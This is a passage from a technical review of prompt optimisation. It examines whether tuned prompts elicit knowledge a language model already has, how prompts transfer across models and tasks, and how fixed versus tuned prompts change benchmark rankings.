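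The winning prompts also raised scores on 500 tasks about topics that appeared in neither the training nor the validation set. The average rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.051 to 0.107. Two repeats of the search gave gains of 0.130 and 0.112. The validation set still exaggerated the improvement, with a first-run gain of 0.202, about 2.6 times the gain on the new topics.

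Nearly half of the winning prompt was training questions with their answers, so memorisation was the obvious explanation to check. Lumer and colleagues scored the prompt on the 24 training tasks. The gain was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics, and the agent got no more answers right than before. On new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 where the prompt contained answers for that topic and 0.154 where it didn't. The groups were small, but there is no sign that the stored answers helped.

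They attribute the exaggeration mainly to choosing among seven candidates with a small, noisy validation set. This is plausible, because the improvement varied so much between tasks that the average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. So even if a prompt contains the answers to its training questions, its score need not come from them.

The rest of the prompt was general rules, such as putting the answer first, giving each claim its own citation and checking that the cited page supports it. Without the stored answers, the prompt produced a gain of 0.047 on 100 test tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full prompt, but neither the 0.047 gain nor the difference between the two was statistically clear. When the optimiser received one overall score instead of a separate comment on each aspect of the citations, the average gain on new topics fell from 0.075 to −0.021, with two runs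 for each type of feedback.

A gain on 500 unseen tasks is strong evidence that the prompt usefully changed the agent's behaviour, but much weaker evidence about what GPT-5.4 knows. On a subset of 200 test tasks, the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%, while each citation score improved by about nine points. The agent could presumably already check its sources, and the new prompt told it when to do so.

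### Patterns shared by tuning and test questions

Researchers usually create the tuning and test sets by splitting one collection at random. The two sets then contain different questions but share the same patterns, which is why the random BERT could score well on LAMA by giving common answers. If 70% of the answers in a yes/no dataset are "yes", a prompt that makes the model always say yes will score about 70% on both sets. Adding more test questions will only make that estimate more precise.

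The bounds above don't help with this, because they limit the difference between a prompt's score on a sample and its score on the population the sample came from. For the "always yes" prompt, that difference is close to zero.

Lumer and colleagues used different topics for training and testing, which removes some of the patterns the two sets would otherwise share. The optimised prompt gained 0.112 on new questions about the training topics and 0.079 on new topics, so splitting the questions at random could have made it look somewhat better. Separate topics can still share an answer format, a scoring rule or a most common answer, so test sets that remove a particular shortcut, such as WIKI-UNI, are still useful.

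When a prompt contains a method that also works on new questions, its wording sometimes helps show whether the model already knew that method. The IFBench prompt that raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 18 to 28 correct answers out of 42 told it to list the requirements, plan an answer that met all of them, and check the draft. The prompt contained no solutions and nothing that a capable model wouldn't know, so most of the gain was probably elicitation. The hearsay prompt for the same model set out a six-step legal test and added only one correct answer out of 49. If the gain had been large, the score alone couldn't have shown whether the model already knew the law.

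### Harder and different questions

Another way to break shared patterns is to test a prompt on questions that differ from the ones used in tuning. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on the same kinds of puzzle with five and seven. They also tuned prompts on GSM8K and tested them on two other sets of arithmetic problems. They compared the tuned prompts with a plain instruction to reason step by step.

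The table gives accuracy on some of the five-object puzzles, averaged over four tuning runs. TextGrad and REVOLVE are existing optimisers that rewrite prompts using written criticism. TextReg, the team's own method, discourages long prompts and discards feedback that applies only to particular examples.

| Puzzle and model | Plain instruction | TextGrad | REVOLVE | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
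| Putting objects in order, Phi-3.5 Mini | 57.0 | 46.1 | 43.4 | 57.9 |
| Putting objects in order, Llama 3 8B | 52.6 | 42.1 | 51.5 | 53.3 |
| Tracking swapped objects, Phi-3.5 Mini | 89.6 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| Tracking swapped objects, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8 | 69.7 | 76.0 | 79.7 |

Across four models and six test sets, TextGrad's prompts did worse than the plain instruction in 14 of 24 comparisons and better in seven. TextReg's prompts did better than the plain instruction in 21. Fu and colleagues think the older methods accumulate narrow rules. In a counting task, for instance, a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps with very few questions, while a rule to list every item before counting helps with any question. Narrow rules can look harmless on held-out questions from the same source.

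Testing a model with a tuned prompt can therefore understate its ability once the questions change. On the five-object ordering puzzles, Phi-3.5 Mini scored 43.4% with REVOLVE's prompt and 57.0% with a one-line instruction. The size of these drops is hard to interpret because Fu and colleagues tuned the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on four other models. Some of the loss may have come from changing the model instead of the questions.

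## Tests on other models and other tasks

Unlike Fu and colleagues, other researchers have tested prompts on the same questions with a different model, or on a different task with the same model. They usually reason that a prompt that exploits a quirk of one model shouldn't help another.

Testing a prompt on other models is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the first model had the knowledge. A French–English dictionary in the prompt would help almost any model translate, and an instruction to reason step by step helps many models without giving them any facts. So a prompt can work on other models because it supplies the information, or because all the models had already learned it.

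When a prompt fails to carry over to another model, the result is just as hard to interpret. Pythia-410M had stored Jang and colleagues' invented capitals, but with the list form it needed the request to end in "is" to produce them. That edit brought out real knowledge in Pythia, but it had much less to add in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered 60% of the same requests without it. But a string of odd tokens that makes one model more likely to give a common answer may also do nothing for another, and in that case there was no knowledge to bring out.

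### Why a soft prompt fits only one model

Soft prompts usually fail in other models because each model learns its own embeddings. The 37th number in a vector has no shared meaning across models, and the vectors may not even have the same length.

Soft prompts can transfer poorly even between models whose vectors are the same length. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) tested soft prompts tuned for factual questions on RoBERTa-large in BERT-large, which also uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. BERT-large got 0.49% of the answers right, and RoBERTa-large got 6.27% right with prompts tuned on BERT-large. Scores this low are not evidence against the original model's knowledge, because the prompts were nearly meaningless to the second model.

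Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained a small network, called a projector, to translate soft prompts from RoBERTa-large to the 11-billion-weight T5:

P′ = W₂ σ(W₁P + b₁) + b₂

Here P is the RoBERTa prompt with its vectors joined into one long list, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and P′ is the prompt for T5. Training sets the values of W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. The team first trained projectors to bring P′ close to a prompt tuned directly on T5 for the same task. This worked for the task used in training, but on other tasks the projected prompts did about as badly as random ones. The team got better results by running T5 with the projected prompt on labelled examples and adjusting the projector until T5 answered correctly.

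The table shows T5's accuracy with two projectors trained this second way, one on laptop reviews and the other on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test task | Random prompt | Prompt tuned on T5 | Laptop-review projector | MNLI projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 49.0 | 97.4 | 89.3 | 48.8 |
| Restaurant reviews | 17.0 | 88.1 | 85.7 | 17.0 |
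| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 31.9 | 93.4 | 33.6 | 88.2 |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 36.4 | 90.0 | 33.9 | 36.8 |

The projector had learned from labelled laptop reviews how to make T5 judge a review, so the 85.7% on restaurant reviews may not show that a RoBERTa prompt brought out a skill in T5. A prompt for one kind of review often works on another, so the score might have been similar if the projector had ignored the RoBERTa prompt and always produced a prompt for laptop reviews. Researchers could check this by feeding the projector random numbers and testing the resulting prompt on restaurant reviews.

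### Reusing a soft prompt on another task

Moving a prompt between tasks on the same model avoids the embedding problem. Su and colleagues tried this with 17 tasks of six types. Prompts tuned on one task generally worked on other tasks of the same type, and sometimes beat a prompt tuned on the target task, especially when the source task had more data. On tasks of a different type, they mostly did no better than random prompts.

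The team also measured how much the internal units activated by different prompts overlapped. This overlap predicted transfer somewhat better than the similarity of the vectors did, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for RoBERTa, against 0.45 for the best vector measure. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that soft prompts stimulate abilities inside the model. They may be right, but tasks of the same type often also share permitted answers, so two prompts that mainly taught the model which answers to give might activate the same units too.

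Vu, Lester and colleagues (2021), in *SPoT*, used a prompt from one task as the starting point for tuning on another. For the 220-million-weight version of T5, this raised the average SuperGLUE score by 10.1 points, from 63.1 with the original prompt-tuning recipe to 73.2. Part of the gain came from tuning for longer, which reached 66.6 from an ordinary starting point. The reused prompt added the other 6.6 points.

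Those 6.6 points may not reflect knowledge that T5 had before any tuning. In one of the 160 task pairs the team tested, starting from a prompt already tuned on MNLI raised the score on a similar task, CB, from 92.7 to 97.0. CB has 250 training examples and MNLI has 393,000. Reporting only that the final prompt was tuned on 250 examples would badly understate how much labelled data had shaped it.

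Another comparison suggests the labels mattered. When the source task was predicting ordinary web text that T5 had already trained on, the SuperGLUE average was 67.7, only about a point higher than without transfer. With MNLI as the source, it was 72.6.

Choosing the source task after seeing the scores also makes transfer look better. Across ten target tasks, using the best of 48 source prompts for each raised the average score from 74.7 to 80.7, but Vu and colleagues chose those prompts using the same scores they reported. When they instead chose the source prompt most similar to an early version of the target's own prompt, without comparing scores, the average was 76.7.

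### Moving to a newer version of a model

Soft prompts may still work when moved to a closely related model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tested soft prompts tuned to find objects in images with Qwen3-VL-8B by applying them unchanged to the newer Qwen3.5-9B. They raised the newer model's average score on the 20 image collections from 9.9 to 10.7. On average, the score rose by 2.9 points in 13 collections and fell by 3.1 in the other seven. The same prompts scored 14.7 on the original model.

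The researchers also transferred the written instructions they had derived from the soft prompts to the new model. The raw vectors did better on 18 of the 20 collections, and the paper concludes that a verbal description loses information that the vectors keep. However, the written instructions were a weak comparison, because they averaged 9.3 on the new model, below the 9.9 it scored with no prompt.

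The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper gives the average for the transferred vectors as 10.7 in one table and 11.6 in another. Each result comes from a single run, and repeated runs of this kind varied by 20–28%. The researchers had also used test scores to choose where in the input to put each original prompt. Still, the transferred vectors won on 18 of 20 collections, which is hard to attribute to noise and contrasts with the near-zero scores for RoBERTa and BERT. The two Qwen models may simply have similar embedding spaces.

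### The chess study

Hard prompts can go into any model that accepts text, so researchers can test their transfer without a projector. The broadest recent test is *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026). It uses 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, half for tuning and half for testing. The model receives a position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and has to name the best one. A puzzle can require up to five moves and counts as solved only if all of them are correct.

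Every search started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The team ran six optimisers, including GEPA and MIPROv2. Of the other four, two only add worked examples, one only rewrites the instruction, and SIMBA compares successful with failed attempts, then adds a rule or an example. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55% of the test puzzles itself, wrote the new instructions for every optimiser that needed a model to write them.

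The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved by the eight target models, averaged over three runs, with the best optimiser for each.

| Target model | Starting prompt | Best tuned prompts | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | SIMBA |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | GEPA |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | SIMBA |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | GEPA |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | GEPA |
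| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | GEPA |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | GEPA |
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | SIMBA |

Four models made statistically significant gains: Flash Lite, DeepSeek, Qwen and Jev. All the gains except Flash Lite's were small. DeepSeek's amounts to ten puzzles out of 559. The statistical tests allow for variation between runs but not for the choice of puzzles. Some prompts lowered scores substantially. One of the optimisers that only add worked examples reduced Luna's score by 8.5 points.

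For the transfer test, the team took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it unchanged to the other seven. Luna, the eighth model, supplied no prompt because its best one was the starting instruction. Of the 49 pairs of prompt and model, 31 gained, 16 lost and two stayed the same. The prompt tuned for Jev produced gains in all seven of its pairs. Without it, 24 of 42 pairs gained, not much more than half.

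These results may be slightly too favourable. Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its test score in a single run and then measured transfer on the same puzzles. A prompt chosen partly because it happened to suit those puzzles could keep some of that advantage on other models.

SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on the model they were tuned for, an average of 7.57 points. The team tried one of these prompts on seven other models, and it lowered the scores of five. On average, SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite were about 78% worked examples and 22% chess advice. The gain on Flash Lite is real, since it held on puzzles outside the tuning set. The examples may have shown Flash Lite how to use chess skill it already had, or they may have taught it patterns that most of the other models failed to pick up. Replacing the best moves in the examples with other legal moves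 could test this. If most of the gain remained, most of it couldn't have come from the correct answers.

Jev's prompt raised the scores of all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek to 17.6%, higher than the average for any optimiser run on DeepSeek itself. Unlike the other models, Jev only picks from the list of legal moves and writes no text, so tuning can't have raised its score by fixing badly formatted answers. This may be why its prompt was less specific to one model.

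The transfer makes a quirk of Jev an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that Jev knew more chess than its original score suggested. GEPA's prompts consisted largely of chess instructions written by a much stronger solver than any of the targets. The advice could have helped the weaker models use something they had already learned, or given them a method they lacked.

Lesort and colleagues also tested whether better puzzle solving led to better play. Flash Lite, DeepSeek and Qwen played up to ten moves against the chess engine Stockfish from ten starting positions, three times each, with and without a tuned prompt. Regret measured how much worse each move was than the engine's choice, in hundredths of a pawn. Average regret fell slightly for all three models, from 56.0 to 52.7 for Flash Lite, but none of the changes was significant.

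The experiment was too small to rule out an improvement. DeepSeek's median regret fell from 47 to 33 and Qwen's from 71 to 48, and both lost fewer games by checkmate. But an ordinary position may only call for a sensible move, not a winning one as in a puzzle. Even if a tuned prompt does bring out skill at puzzles, that would not by itself show that the model knows how to play chess.

### Unreadable prompts

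If hard prompts worked only through their meaning, garbled ones shouldn't transfer. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) had Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, answer an ordinary request 100 times, then used gradients to search for another prompt that made those answers probable. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". Vicuna's answers to this garbled prompt were statistically much closer to the originals than its answers to a readable paraphrase by GPT-4.

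The team gave 100 of these "evil twins" to 14 models, including Vicuna-7B itself, and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original request. The share with the top rating was 71% for Vicuna-7B, 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku.

The twins often keep the important words, which helps explain why they work on other models. A capable model can guess what someone wants from "aerate soil" and "ways". The odd tokens also matter, since replacing tokens at random did more harm to the twins than to ordinary prompts. In this example, the prompt mainly carries the request from one model to another. It doesn't mention any method of aerating soil, so each model probably drew its answer from its own weights. GPT-4 rated how well the responses fitted the request, so its ratings are a poor measure of what the models know.

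### Shortened prompts

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) gives the clearest case of a prompt that fails elsewhere even though the original model has the ability. The prompt included a worked example showing how to turn requests for Python functions into numbered requirements and logical formulas. For each of six models, an algorithm kept deleting parts of the example as long as the model's output on two test requests stayed the same. On average, it removed 65% of the characters.

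Llama-3.3-70B reproduced its original output in all ten repeat runs with a prompt shortened to about 29 tokens. The same prompt gave the other five models an average accuracy of about 49%. Gemma 2 9B's shortened prompt, at about 90 tokens, gave the other models an average of 97%. Qwen2.5-32B's 63-token prompt worked perfectly on that model but produced no usable output in any other.

The six models make 30 pairs in which one model receives another's prompt. At the least random setting, 22 of these pairs gave usable output, and their average accuracy was 78%. If the eight failures are counted as zero, the average is about 57%.

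The algorithm only deleted text, so it can't have given Llama any information that wasn't in the full example. Llama could fill in the missing parts but most of the other models couldn't, which is what we would expect of a model-specific key. The longer prompts probably worked better on other models because they still contained more of the method, so here good transfer goes along with a prompt that supplies more information. The study covers one prompt and one task, and Alfageeh and colleagues measured accuracy on the same two requests that guided the deletions.

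### Why the studies disagree

These studies measured transfer against different baselines, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The chess gains are relative to a bare one-sentence instruction, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The 78% from Alfageeh and colleagues is the share of the full prompt's effect that survived, not a gain. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned on three other image-and-text models worked well on Qwen3.5-4B. They beat a prompt that TextGrad had tuned for Qwen3.5-4B by 1.2 to 2.8 points, but fell short of the paper's own method run directly on that model.

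Whether a prompt works on other models also depends on the task. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used prompts to make creative writing more varied. Ten prompts found on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights improved all six measures of variety and novelty on two Qwen models with 30 and 32 billion. Many different outputs count as success in that task, so a prompt only has to push a model away from its usual answer, which is not enough when a question has one right answer.

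Whether an optimised prompt works on another model may depend even more on the kind of prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts on Qwen3.5-9B for sorting the messages of a group chat into separate conversations, then tested them on Gemma-4-12B. Optimised task instructions, which contained rules, examples and a decision procedure, nearly always beat the starting prompt on Gemma. Optimised chat layouts usually did worse than the starting prompt on Gemma, although they had consistently helped Qwen.

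The difference between garbled prompts and readable advice may explain conflicting results about model size. Melamed and colleagues found that garbled prompts tuned on small Pythia models transferred poorly to larger ones, while prompts from large models worked well on small ones. In the chess study, readable advice tuned for the weak Jev helped the stronger DeepSeek. A garbled prompt depends much more than readable advice on how a particular model responds to particular tokens, and a larger model may respond to them differently.

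Models react differently to the same words, even when they agree on the answer. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from the prompts for a set of yes/no questions and measured how much each model's confidence changed. For a typical pair of models, the changes in one model's confidence accounted for only 17% of the variation in the other's changes. When no words were deleted, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, though much of that came from the models agreeing on whether the answer was yes or no.

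Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, found such differences without using a task. She had six models repeatedly add their most probable next token while looking back only two tokens, and counted how often they got stuck repeating one token. Putting the same nine-token text in front raised this share from 21% to 98% in one model and cut it from 51% to zero in another. Most of the models stop getting stuck with longer text, so the effect can't be measured there and may have little bearing on normal use. But the experiment shows that a prompt can push two models in opposite directions even when no knowledge is involved.

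This problem, called "model drifting", matters in practice to engineers who change models. PromptBridge is meant to solve it by converting a prompt for one model into a prompt for another. When used to measure knowledge, conversion has the same drawback as Su and colleagues' projector. The converted prompt may work partly because of what the converter learned about the new model and its tasks.

### Testing on a model that lacks the knowledge

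*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* treats successful transfer as evidence that access to the correct labels did not cause overfitting. The result is evidence against overfitting to one model. But the prompt may also have gained general information about the task from the labels, which would help any model able to use it.

*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes a possible example. It reports training a prompt-writing model to help Gemini 2.5 Flash with bracket-matching problems, then using it with two related models. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 72.5% to 80%, and the smaller Flash-Lite from 42.5% to 47.5%. The paper suggests that the prompts contain general rules of logic and that a model needs a certain amount of reasoning ability to follow them. If so, the prompts may well supply the method, and a small gain may mean only that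 the model receiving them was too weak to apply it.

A more informative test would give the prompt to a model that can follow it but can't know the answers. Suppose researchers tune a prompt on facts about people appointed to office in 2026, using a model trained after those appointments, and then give the prompt to an older model from the same family, trained before them. If the older model's score on other 2026 appointments rises just as much, the prompt is supplying answers or helping the model guess. If only the newer model improves on those appointments, stored knowledge is the more likely explanation, provided the prompt also raises the older model's score on appointments made before its training ended. Otherwise, the older model might have failed because the prompt didn't suit it.

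## Benchmark rankings and safety evaluations under fixed and tuned prompts

The same prompt can help one model and hurt another, so the choice of prompt can determine which model comes first on a benchmark. People who run benchmarks disagree about whether the fair choice is to give every model the same prompt, tune a separate prompt for each, or average each model's score over many prompts.

### Three ways to compare models

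Tests that choose prompts in different ways measure different things, so they can rank the same two models differently and all be correct. Suppose model X gets 70% right with each of four prompts, while model Y gets 60% with three of them and 80% with the fourth. If both models get the same prompt, X wins with three of the four. If each model gets its best prompt, Y wins by 80% to 70%. On average over the four prompts, X wins by 70% to 65%.

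HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a benchmarking framework from Stanford, normally gives every model the same simple prompt for each task. Aali and colleagues explain that its designers wanted to encourage models that work through a generic interface, without "model-specific incantations". Using a fixed prompt also takes few resources and stops developers from raising their scores by tuning prompts more than their competitors do.

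The case for tuning comes mainly from people who build products. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, point out that companies commonly tune the prompt for each model they use, so a model that comes second with the standard prompt may be the best choice after tuning. *DSPy* (2023), which introduced the framework of that name, proposes comparing models on a task with a stated program and a stated tuning strategy. Other researchers can repeat such a comparison, but its result depends on the program and the optimiser as well as the model, so it is weaker evidence about the model alone.

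Averaging over many prompts makes the result depend less on any one wording, and the spread of scores shows how much wording matters. But the average still depends on which prompts are chosen, and a set with many clumsy ones will lower the score of a model that does well with any sensible request.

Rankings are less reliable when developers can choose their own prompts, as they can on the leaderboard for embedding models in *One prompt is not enough*. Of the six models in that study, bge-large ranked fifth when all of them used default prompts, but third when it used its best prompt and the others kept the defaults. Any of the six could come first, even the one that normally came last, if it used its best prompt and the others used their worst. Nobody would run that last comparison in good faith, but bge-large could rise from fifth to third just because its developer tuned prompts more than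 the others did.

### How much wording and format matter

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that changes as small as punctuation can affect a model's accuracy. Vera Zúñiga summarises two of their other findings. A format's performance on one model was only weakly related to its performance on another. When the researchers tested sets of three formats, each slightly different from the last, accuracy rose or fell steadily across the set only about a third of the time, as expected by chance. An optimiser therefore can't count on reaching the best format through a series of small improvements.

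Rankings can change too. *Brittlebench* (2026) made single changes to benchmark prompts, such as adding typos or padding them with quotation marks and blank lines. The order of six open-weight models changed in 63% of cases. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because even one swap between two nearly equal models counts as a change.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Multiple-choice scoring commonly checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, without letting it write an answer. For open questions, a program often looks for the answer in a fixed format, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the format differs. Hua and colleagues instead had the models write full answers and used another language model to judge whether each one matched the correct answer.

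"Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs" tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. With rigid scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

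The table shows how well the rankings of the same four models agreed across templates. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was always the same, and 0 means the orders were unrelated.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Rigid scoring can produce stable rankings. On MATH, where the program could recognise different ways of writing the same expression, the rankings of all seven models were as stable as with the judge, at 0.96.

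The improvement in stability may come partly from reasoning and not just from fairer marking. A model that writes a full answer can reason before committing to an option, which it can't do if the tester only compares the probabilities of the options.

People also checked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark. For 73% of the questions, Gemma 2 was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this was true of only 52%. So on nearly half of those questions, the wording affected whether the model was right, even though the changes largely cancelled out in its average score. Hua and colleagues make a good case that average scores are more stable than people had thought, but their results don't show the same for individual answers.

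A judge also has a prompt, and its wording can matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the judge model fixed and gave it five paraphrases of its instructions. The study compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ, which checks every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When the judge assessed whether answers to factual questions were correct, τ was only 0.18. Among four models, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. Hua and colleagues found almost no change in their rankings when they replaced the judge model, but they didn't vary the wording of the judge's prompt in that test.

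### HELM scores with tuned prompts

In November 2025, Aali and colleagues tested whether HELM's fixed prompts understate what models can do. They compared five kinds of prompt on four models and seven benchmarks, four of them medical. The first was HELM's own prompt without worked examples or a request for reasoning. The second put the same instruction into DSPy's format, and the third added a request to reason step by step. The last two came from optimisers. One searched randomly for good worked examples, and the other, MIPROv2, tuned both instructions and examples. The table gives average accuracy across the seven benchmarks.

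| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 64.8 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| DSPy's format | 65.1 | 61.7 | 59.7 | 73.2 |
| DSPy's format with reasoning | 69.4 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 72.7 |
| Random search for examples | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 73.1 |
| MIPROv2 | 69.8 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 73.1 |

The average gain over HELM's prompts was about 4 points, and nearly all of it came from asking the models to reason. Claude rose from 64.8% to 69.4% with reasoning, and MIPROv2 added only another 0.4 points. OpenAI's o3 Mini, which already reasons before answering, gained little from being asked to. For the other three models, most of the gain probably came from eliciting what they already knew, since asking for reasoning supplies no facts.

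Asking for reasoning also lengthened the prompt much less than adding worked examples did. The reasoning prompt was 164 tokens longer than HELM's, while MIPROv2's prompts, which included worked examples, were about 1,700 tokens longer.

The team offers a mathematical reason why tuning adds so little once a model reasons. The probability of an answer is a sum over the possible lines of reasoning *r*:

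p(answer | question, prompt) = Σ p(*r* | question, prompt) × p(answer | question, *r*, prompt)

They argue that if two prompts lead to a similar mix of reasoning, the most probable answer should change only on questions where two answers were nearly tied. This assumes that the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning, which may not be true. The argument also relies on averaging over many lines of reasoning, but the experiments followed only the most probable one. A later version of the paper, retitled *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, presents the pattern only as an empirical finding.

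Aali and colleagues also compared the models by their "ceiling", each model's best score with any of the prompts. This reversed the order of two models on three benchmarks. The 95% confidence intervals for these scores extend about 2 to 3 points either way.

| Benchmark | Models | HELM's fixed prompt | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 78.4 / 80.6 |
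| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 90.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 |

Only GPT-4o's new lead on GSM8K is clearly larger than the uncertainty. On MMLU-Pro, the two models' intervals overlap both before and after the prompts changed. Claude led with all three prompts that asked for reasoning, but those scores used the same questions, so they aren't independent confirmation. On MedCalc-Bench, a 13-point gap between Claude and o3 Mini practically disappeared once Claude had a better prompt. A count of reversed rankings misses this important change.

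A ceiling is also slightly too high because the team chose the best prompt by its test score. With five prompts, luck would typically add at most about 1.5 points on a benchmark with 1,000 questions and about 3 points on the smallest benchmark, which has 308. Luck can't explain the average gain of 4 points, because each of the three prompts with reasoning produced that gain separately.

Each result comes from one run of the optimiser, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs. In the later version, which adds two models, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% on MMLU-Pro with a simple request for reasoning but 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt. MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation examples for that benchmark, far fewer than the 200 or more it is meant for.

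Aali and colleagues allowed fewer than 200 tokens per answer, which may be too few for a model that reasons first and may have lowered some scores. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested prompts from GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad under such a limit. Between 13.9% and 47.0% of the responses ended before giving any answer. These truncated responses accounted for most of the large drop in source citation that the optimised prompts at first seemed to cause. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the problem disappeared and accuracy rose further.

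Truncation might also explain why Qwen3 4B beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model, on the school maths problems in GSM8K in the later version of Aali and colleagues' paper. Qwen3 4B scored 91.9%, while Claude's best score was 84.0%.

Across six models, the average gain was 6 points, and rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The clearest case of a fixed prompt understating a model is Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science. Putting HELM's instruction into DSPy's format, with no examples and no request for reasoning, raised its score from 40.4% to 55.8%, though the change of format can't have added to the model's knowledge of science.

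### Tuning before ranking

Sadjoli and colleagues go further and recommend tuning the prompt for each candidate model before choosing one for an application. They compared five anonymised models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five datasets from the software company SAP. They tuned the instructions with TextGrad on all eight datasets, and on the public ones they also used MIPRO to tune instructions and worked examples together. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

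| Model | Standard prompt | Tuned instructions | Standard prompt, random examples | Tuned instructions and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3 | 82.0 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| B | 85.0 | 89.7 | 88.7 | 93.0 |
| C | 80.7 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 82.3 |
| D | 81.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 94.7 |
| E | 81.3 | 88.7 | 92.7 | 88.3 |

Model D, the smallest model whose size the paper gives, went from joint third to first when the team tuned the instructions. One published example suggests why. Asked how many trees a man has left, the model correctly worked out 91 but ended its response with "after 10 years". The scoring program takes the last number in the response, so it recorded the answer as 10. The tuned prompt told the model to highlight the final answer at the end, and the program then marked the same calculation correct.

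This supports Hua and colleagues' point about rigid scoring. Tuning the prompt corrected an unfairly low score, but a better scoring program could have corrected it without a separate prompt for each model.

A ranking based on tuned prompts can also be unfair to a model. Random worked examples raised Model C's score to 92.7%, level with the best, but with MIPRO's prompt it scored 82.3% and came last. The drop is evidence of a poor prompt search rather than weak maths ability.

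Across the eight datasets, the rankings before and after tuning the instructions had an average τ of only 0.23. Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that tuning greatly affects rankings, but several features of the study make this figure hard to rely on:

- After tuning, all five models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% on the 500 questions of OpenbookQA. Chance alone typically moves such a score by nearly a point, so much of their order may be noise.
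- On a set of questions for a business consultant, where τ was −0.40, there were only 74 test examples.
- The test set for turning requests into database queries consisted of all 56 available examples, including the ones used for tuning.
- The results table repeats GSM8K's tuned scores for MMLU, although the text names a different winner for each.

The team didn't repeat any searches either. The study shows that tuning can change which model ranks first, but it probably overstates how often such a change would hold up on new questions.

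Tuning a prompt doesn't always help. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini on six tasks with 200 questions each. The model averaged 74.5% with plain prompts and between 74.0% and 74.3% with tuned ones. Adding labelled examples worked better. The best method retrieved the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300 and reached 78.3%. The difference between the best and second-best methods was not statistically significant on any task.

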